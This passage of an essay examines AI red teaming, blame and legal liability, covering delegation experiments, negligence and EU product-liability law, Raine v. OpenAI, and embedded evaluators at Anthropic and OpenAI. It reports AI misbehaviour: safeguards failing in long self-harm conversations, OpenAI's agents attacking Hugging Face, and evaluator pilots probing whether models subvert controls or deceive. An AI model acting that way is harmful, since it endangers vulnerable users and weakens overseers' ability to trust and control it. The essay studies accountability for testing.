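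One reasonable explanation is that the large company might not have known what the buyer would do. Paharia and colleagues tested this with 518 people in Kentucky, keeping the final price at $9 in every story.

| What the large company did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sold the drug, knowing the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 |
| Hired another firm to sell it at $9 under contract | 6.62 |
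| Sold the drug, with no mention of what it knew | 5.85 |

Involving a contracted firm improved the large company's rating, even though that firm was only carrying out the large company's plan. A smaller group read all four stories together. They were more lenient only when it was unclear what the company knew, and they rated the contract about as harshly as the direct price rise.

Drawing attention to motives also helped. Participants rated the company 5.42 if they first considered whether it had sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, and 4.40 if they considered this only after rating it.

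A story about an AI accident that says "the company released a chatbot that experts had tested" encourages readers to judge the release by itself. These results suggest that a journalist could also report what the executives knew and ask readers how they would judge the same release if the company had never mentioned the experts. If the executives knew about the flaw, this comparison should make the experts' involvement less of an excuse. If they had good reason to trust a thorough test, the comparison would make that clear too.

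### Whether people take less care

Sharing a task could also make harm more likely by changing how people behave before anyone assigns blame. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents were involved, often close to nothing.

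This differs from the Zurich game, where delegation barely changed how often receivers lost out. Hiring may be part of the reason, because someone who repeatedly chooses an agent can drop the generous ones without asking anyone to be selfish. A developer that regularly buys red teaming could likewise drop strict testing firms. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's summary, Hamman and colleagues explain their result by diffusion of responsibility, in which the person who hires feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

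Paharia and colleagues also cite a variant of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give a stranger electric shocks. Participants were even more willing to obey when they could direct someone else to give the shocks. Distance from the victim seems to make it easier both to do harm and to be forgiven for it.

These experiments are about selfishness and obedience. Carelessness is a different problem, because two people who both want to prevent harm may each rely on the other. Suppose a nurse who checks drug doses alone misses 10 per cent of errors. If a second nurse checks just as carefully and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 30 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, which is hardly better than one careful nurse. If each misses 40 per cent, together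 they miss 16 per cent, and the hospital would be safer with one nurse checking alone.

The same could happen when a developer's engineers and an outside red team both test a model. The engineers may stop looking for bad drug advice because pharmacists will check it later, while the pharmacists assume the engineers have already removed the obvious mistakes. Something similar happened with the Nimrod safety case, but one disaster can't show how common the problem is. The delegation games didn't measure how hard anyone looked for mistakes.

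Testing might also make executives feel they have already done their duty, which could make them more willing to take a risk elsewhere. Psychologists call this moral licensing. The delegation games can't test for it either, because the dictators didn't do anything good before making their choice.

### From a game to a release

Some companies openly sell the service of taking blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that supplied temporary executives to make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the new leadership could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards their predecessor. This shows that the service has customers outside the laboratory, but not how well it works.

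The Zurich experiment was designed to exclude the usual good reasons for delegating. The second student had no special knowledge, so a dictator who delegated couldn't claim to be relying on an expert. Pharmacists who test a medical chatbot do know more than the executives, so some of the reduction in blame after an honest test may be fair. The games are stronger evidence that people blame someone less for acting through another party than that this leniency is always wrong.

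Students playing for a few dollars also knew everyone's options and who had chosen what. After a chatbot injures someone, the public may not know whether the testers found the flaw or whether an executive read their report. This uncertainty could help the developer, as it helped the drug company in the Kentucky stories, or hurt the developer if people assume the worst about a large company. Nobody in the games was injured, and people may be much less forgiving of a serious injury than of a lost $4.

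None of these experiments involved an AI system. A more direct test would give three groups of people the story of the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin. One group would read that nobody had tested the chatbot, another that a red team had found nothing, and a third that a red team had reported the flaw before the launch. Participants would rate how much they blame the developer and any red team separately, so that blaming one more wouldn't force them to blame the other less.

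## When testing becomes a legal defence

If the woman who took ibuprofen with her warfarin sues the developer, jurors will learn far more than a short news story could tell them. Her lawyers can demand the red team's report, the emails about it and the minutes of the meeting where executives approved the launch. Both sides may want to show the jury the report, the developer because it shows that pharmacists spent weeks attacking the chatbot, and the woman's lawyers because of its page about blood thinners.

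### Evidence of care and evidence of knowledge

Someone who sues for negligence has to show, among other things, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have. Testing a product before release is part of taking care, so a thorough test helps the developer. But if the test finds a danger, the result also proves that the developer knew about it, and a reasonable company does more about a danger it knows about.

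In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the red team's results imply that the chatbot will approve ibuprofen for 1,000 patients on warfarin in a year. If one in 50 of them bleeds badly, at an average loss of $50,000, the expected loss is 1,000 × 1/50 × $50,000, or $1 million. A developer that refused to spend $200,000 on a fix would be negligent. Jurors rarely do this sum, and nobody can price an injury exactly. But without the finding, the woman's lawyers would have to estimate P themselves, and the developer could call their estimate guesswork.

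Ford's own crash tests counted heavily against it in the California case *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*. In 1972 a car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and ruptured its fuel tank. The fire killed the driver and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's tests had revealed the weakness, and cheap changes would have reduced it. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981 because there was evidence that Ford's managers had consciously disregarded the danger.

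Skipping the crash tests would also have been risky for Ford, since a court can find a company negligent for dangers it should have known about. But a company that never looked for them is harder to accuse of conscious disregard, so it may escape punitive damages. This gives companies a reason not to look, or to look without writing much down.

A developer can also have its lawyers commission the red team, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the report out of court. In the United States, privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so engineers would still have to answer questions about what the chatbot did. And a company that cites a test as proof that it was careful usually can't withhold the test report.

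### Why a good test rarely ends the case

A developer might argue that it tested its chatbot as thoroughly as anyone else in the industry. Judge Learned Hand rejected this kind of argument in 1932, in a case about a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*. The *Hooper* and another tug had lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither had a working radio to pick up the weather forecast, and most other tug owners didn't supply radios either. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

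Even if red teaming has become the AI industry's standard of care, as *Operational Agency* maintains, a developer that follows the standard can still lose a negligence case. If every developer tested medical answers only in English, a court could decide that they were all careless. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation similarly, as evidence of care that a jury may find insufficient, and violating a regulation tends to hurt a company's case more than compliance helps it. Legislators can make compliance decisive, but they must do so deliberately.

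Good testing is an even weaker defence under strict product liability, where a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. In California, a design can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. A month of excellent red teaming doesn't change either fact about the chatbot. The state's Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that jurors may hear about industry practice when it helps them weigh a design's risks and benefits, but that meeting the industry's standard is no defence in itself.

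Testing matters more if the woman claims that the developer failed to warn her. California requires manufacturers to warn of dangers they knew about or that the best available scientific knowledge would have revealed. The red team's finding would prove that the developer knew of the danger, and the developer could hardly argue that science could not have revealed it when its own pharmacists had found it.

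A developer can therefore be liable without deserving blame, like the bakery that has to pay for the fence its driver knocked down. A developer can also deserve blame and still win the lawsuit, for instance if the woman can't prove that she took the ibuprofen because of the chatbot's answer.

### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A company can't escape this liability through its terms of use.

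The directive does not treat information as a product, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or merely information. The argument for calling it a defect seems stronger the more the advice results from how the developer designed and trained the model.

A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, when interpreting an older version of the defence, that this standard refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. National governments have some freedom to remove the defence.

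A clean red-teaming report therefore proves much less than a developer might hope. The developer would have a good case if two new drugs had an interaction that no pharmacologist knew about. But if its testers overlooked warfarin or never tried Portuguese, other people could have found the flaw with existing methods. The defence also covers the period when the product is still under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can update its chatbot every week has to keep up with medical discoveries after launch as well as before.

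The directive also makes it risky to hide test results. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could expose findings that a developer has kept secret, though only after someone has been hurt.

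### What the Raine family alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known American lawsuit about chatbot testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, of selling a defective product, and of failing to warn users.

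In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before Google planned to present its new model. They cite press reports that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming. They also quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

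If the testers had said that one week was enough, OpenAI could claim to have relied on experts. But the Raines allege that testers inside the company asked for more time to test properly and Altman refused. If that is true, the request is evidence that he knew the test was inadequate. The Raines are suing up to ten unnamed employees who they believe helped bypass the testing rules, and up to ten investors who they believe pushed for the early launch. They haven't named any outside testers as defendants.

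The Raines also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5 per cent in longer conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, although it had designed the model for long conversations. If so, OpenAI made a serious mistake in the scope of its testing.

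The two scores don't prove everything the family wants them to. OpenAI published the lower score four months after Adam died, and it doesn't show that anyone at the company knew the figure in May 2024. It also doesn't mean that ordinary conversations about self-harm went wrong about a quarter of the time, since companies often choose difficult conversations for such tests.

A statement by OpenAI may be more damaging. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. The family argues that OpenAI discovered this either during the rushed testing or in the months that followed. If OpenAI knew before the launch, it released a model with a known flaw. If it found out afterwards but before April 2025, the launch may have been an honest mistake, and its wrong would be failing to fix the flaw or warn users.

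### How OpenAI answers

In court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said that he had suffered recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argued that the family's complaint quoted selectively from his chats and that the court needed the full picture.

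OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of the product. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a news report on the filing, lists the terms of use the company cited: users under 18 needed a parent's consent, nobody was allowed to use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safeguards, and users accepted that they relied on it at their own risk. This resembles Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability. Whatever their legal force, the terms are a weak moral defence if OpenAI expected teenagers to ignore them.

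OpenAI defended the launch by stating that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, but the Raines cite the same testing as proof that the company was careless. A trial could settle much of this disagreement, because OpenAI's records should contain the relevant facts, such as how many long conversations the testers tried and what they told Altman.

The 100 referrals to help are evidence that the safeguards often worked as intended. But they also suggest that the software repeatedly detected that something was wrong, which fits the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline without stopping it. A red team that had tried a months-long conversation might have asked what the software should do after the tenth referral.

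### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until the court had assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In July the families' lawyers told the new judge, Ethan Schulman, that there could be 50 or more lawsuits, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' case in August. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These procedural orders do not decide whether OpenAI tested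 GPT-4o properly.

The judge will have to address OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. If he agrees, the families will lose their strict product liability claims and have to rely on others, such as negligence. That would help OpenAI overall, but its testing would come under closer scrutiny, because negligence depends on how careful the company was.

Courts have not settled whether an AI chatbot counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's death after he used a chatbot, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about its design proceed. In *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), the law firm Winston & Strawn reads the ruling as treating the app as a product when the defect lies in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open and notes that the case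 settled before the court reached the merits.

California's lawsuits over social media suggest what might happen if the families lose this argument. In October 2023, a judge there rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims against all the companies and a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed dangers (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike*, 2024). Internal findings are especially useful to people who claim concealment because they can help show that the company knew about the danger.

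OpenAI may also be protected by Section 230, a federal law that has largely shielded websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It is uncertain whether the law covers text that a company's own model writes.

In a federal case in Florida, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting was planning and that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Red teaming wouldn't refute the first point, because testers can establish that a chatbot tends to encourage violent users, but not that a particular user is about to hurt someone. Whether knowing about that tendency is enough to make a company liable is a separate legal question.

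Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but also of rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. Under this theory, a developer can be liable for misleading publicity about its testing. An announcement that independent experts had red-teamed the medical chatbot might reassure customers, but it could also become evidence against the developer if it gave a false impression.

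### A shield for the largest disasters

A good test result is usually only evidence, so some developers and politicians want it to carry more legal weight. A liability shield, or safe harbour, protects a company from claims if it meets set conditions.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, one of the broadest proposals, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, including disasters involving biological or nuclear weapons. In return, the developer would need a public safety plan, but the bill had no measure to enforce it, according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. A developer that caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly would lose this protection.

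In April 2026 OpenAI supported the bill, saying the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill that would make developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. Experts told Munis that the OpenAI-backed bill was unlikely to pass.

Under the bill, a developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could face claims from all of them, but might owe them nothing if it injured 100. The rule about recklessness is a bigger problem. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer could more easily show that it wasn't reckless if it had never tested for the danger. Its public plan might promise red teaming, but if nobody enforced the plan, a vague test could leave the developer safer in court than a rigorous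 one.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that companies engaged in very dangerous activities usually can't avoid liability by showing they meant no harm. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because the developer would give so little in exchange for almost complete protection.

### Certificates, model cards and the opposite approach

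Other proposals require more of the developer or protect it less. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injuries or damaged property. This would at least have required someone outside the company to look at the model. But because the certificate would have been worth a lot of money, the developer would have had good reason to look for a lenient certifier, as factory owners allegedly do when they need a certificate such as SA8000.

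The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in 2025, would apply when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. The developer would be immune from many claims over the AI's mistakes if it published a model card and the model's main design instructions, unless it had been reckless or committed deliberate misconduct. The bill would not affect the woman who asked the chatbot herself, but if her doctor had asked it, she might be able to sue only the doctor.

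This arrangement has some merit, because a doctor knows about warfarin, can check the answer, and has a duty to the patient. American courts often let drug makers meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. But a doctor can act on a warning only if it is specific. "The model may make mistakes about medicines" would be almost useless, while a doctor who read that "the model approved ibuprofen for patients on warfarin in 12 of 400 tests" would know what to check. If both warnings gave developers the same legal protection, developers would have little reason to write the specific one.

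The best argument for shields is that the present rules penalise developers for honesty. Ford's crash tests helped Grimshaw's lawyers, and a frank red-teaming report would help the lawyers of the woman in hospital. If developers respond by testing less, or by training testers to write bland reports, more people may get hurt. A company that knew it would be protected might give testers more time and publish their findings. Small developers might also enter the market without risking bankruptcy over one unforeseeable mistake.

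This argument is most convincing when the shield depends on good testing and a serious response to the findings. It is much weaker when a developer can gain immunity just by publishing a document. Edelman and colleagues found that American judges tended to treat an employer's complaints office as a sign of fairness without asking whether it worked. A shield could oblige judges to make the same mistake with a safety plan. There is also no reliable standard to write into the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what the assessors want to measure.

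Lawmakers could encourage honesty with less sweeping protection. American courts already bar injured people from using a company's later repairs as proof that it had been negligent, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, though California allows such evidence in strict liability cases. Lawmakers could let courts presume that a developer who tested well took proper care, unless an injured person proves otherwise, for instance by showing that executives ignored a severe finding. The developer would get some credit for testing but would still have to defend its decision to release the system.

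Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wants to move the law in the other direction. In October 2026 she presented a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm caused by their AI agents and make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Easier lawsuits would give developers a stronger financial reason to prevent harm, including by testing. They would also make frank test reports legally riskier for developers to keep, so such a law would work best if courts could penalise companies that avoided looking for problems.

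### Whether the testers can be sued

The woman might also consider suing the testing firm. Thousands of women in Europe sued the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland after a scandal over breast implants. The French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across the EU. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

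Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to do everything necessary to find out. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

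That did not make certifiers immune. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court held that a certifier that neglects its duties can be liable to patients. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland had maintained that it was a victim of PIP's deception. That was partly true, but a deceived certifier may still be to blame for making the deception so easy.

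The distinction between a general duty to search and a duty to follow up warning signs would be useful in AI testing too. A red team can't discover everything a developer has hidden, but if the chatbot gives one alarming answer about blood thinners, a competent team should ask more questions of that kind.

An AI testing firm may have less legal exposure than TÜV Rheinland, which had an official role in a system meant to protect patients. The new EU directive lists the businesses that can be liable for a defective product, such as manufacturers and importers, and a firm that only tests isn't among them. An injured person would usually have to sue the firm for negligence and explain why the firm owed a duty to someone it had never met.

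A public endorsement can create such a duty. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation*, a 1969 California case, a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. The court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because customers were meant to trust the seal, but rejected her claim that the publisher was strictly liable as if it had made the shoes. An AI testing firm that reports privately to the developer has made no such public endorsement, but it comes closer to making one if it lets the developer print "independently tested" beside the testing firm's logo. That is another reason to insist that the developer also print the limits of the test.

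Suing a certifier doesn't absolve the manufacturer. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud, whatever TÜV Rheinland had failed to notice. The women sued TÜV Rheinland largely because PIP had collapsed and couldn't pay. People hurt by a large developer's model have less reason to sue a small evaluator, since the developer has far more money. But if a start-up released the chatbot and then went bankrupt, the testing firm and its insurer might be the only ones able to pay the woman's hospital bill, even if the firm deserved very little of the blame.

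## Keeping testers independent of the developer

PIP chose and paid the company that certified its implants, and it always knew when the inspectors were coming. AI developers often have similar power over their testers. An experiment with pollution auditors in India shows how much can change when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an annual environmental audit to the state regulator. Auditors visit three times a year to measure a factory's air and water pollution. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

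Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
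- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they found.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

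The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers sent engineers to some of these plants too. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of the plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

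Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some still did, judging by the suspiciously large number of readings just below the limit. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were a modest 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

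The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforced each other. A plant could have bribed a well-paid auditor without the repeat visits, and auditors would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if they hadn't been randomly assigned.

### Copying the reform with a handful of evaluators

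Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any of them could measure smoke. AI has only a handful of qualified outside evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might assign biologists to investigate whether a model deceives its users.

A regulator or an independent fund, rather than the developer, could still choose the testers. It could find two or three competent teams for each subject and rotate them. With so few teams, it would have to check for friendships and past jobs that tie testers to the developer, as well as money.

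The central pool would be easier to copy because it works with any number of evaluators. Developers would pay into the pool, which would pay evaluators the same amount whatever they found. The pool should also buy the computing power evaluators need, since even those who refuse payment often get it free from the developer.

A second team could also rerun a random fifth of the first team's tests, if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available. But this would only show whether the first team reported its results accurately. To find what the first team never thought to try, the second team would need time to explore on its own.

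Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy because nobody knows how many flaws a model has. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. In red teaming, an independent laboratory could train a copy of the medical chatbot to approve ibuprofen for patients on warfarin, but only in Portuguese, and see which testing firms found and reported the flaw. A firm that found no planted flaws would need to explain why, though even one that found them all might still miss real ones.

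Evaluators can also imitate the surprise visits by keeping their questions secret, so that the developer can't train its model to answer them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on a confidential testing method in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

The Gujarat experiment is only an analogy for AI testing. The engineers could measure smoke at the same chimney with the same equipment, while two honest red teams may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

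### Five conditions for working inside a company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, an arrangement known as embedding. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Tests on a finished model can't catch problems that arise during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The danger can also depend on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs.

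On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full control over what they write. The developer must not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
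2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The developer may redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they criticise the company.
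5. Their access should equal that of the company's own senior risk assessors, and they should be able to talk to staff in private.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, and people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of work and so have an interest in getting better access. The conditions are still a useful standard for judging the later agreements, because the signatories published them first.

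### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

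*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

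A large assessment that METR published three weeks later shows why the breadth of these categories matters. METR studied how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and its best estimate was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, starting in August, and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

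Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report discloses this and lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The narrower October categories might not have helped much if the missing evidence concerned the design of Anthropic's models.

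Redactions had mattered less in METR's earlier pilot with four developers. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The difference in subject may explain this, since details of how a company speeds up its research are more useful to competitors than a list of its models' misbehavior.

METR's access also revealed a discrepancy that testers could not have found by attacking a chatbot. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true factor was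 above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both findings help outsiders judge what Anthropic knew.

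### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

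Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception.

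Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who also commented on Anthropic's risk reports, thinks this looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the help but cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a company that helps improve a model is in an awkward position if it also has to tell the public whether the model is safe.

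OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo restrict the testers in several ways. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff who will work there and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and give that committee the complete report.

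Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, and OpenAI declines to confirm this. Unless Apollo finds other evidence, it can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule may keep gossip out of the reports, but it gives OpenAI a great deal of control over testimony about its conduct.

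Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

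| What the letter asks for | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR took no payment for its assessment | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations | SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate | Four, with different tasks |
| Freedom to publish | No veto; redactions in preset categories | Transluce controls its text; OpenAI can request broad redactions and delays |
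| Protection from retaliation | METR may criticise redactions publicly | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee |
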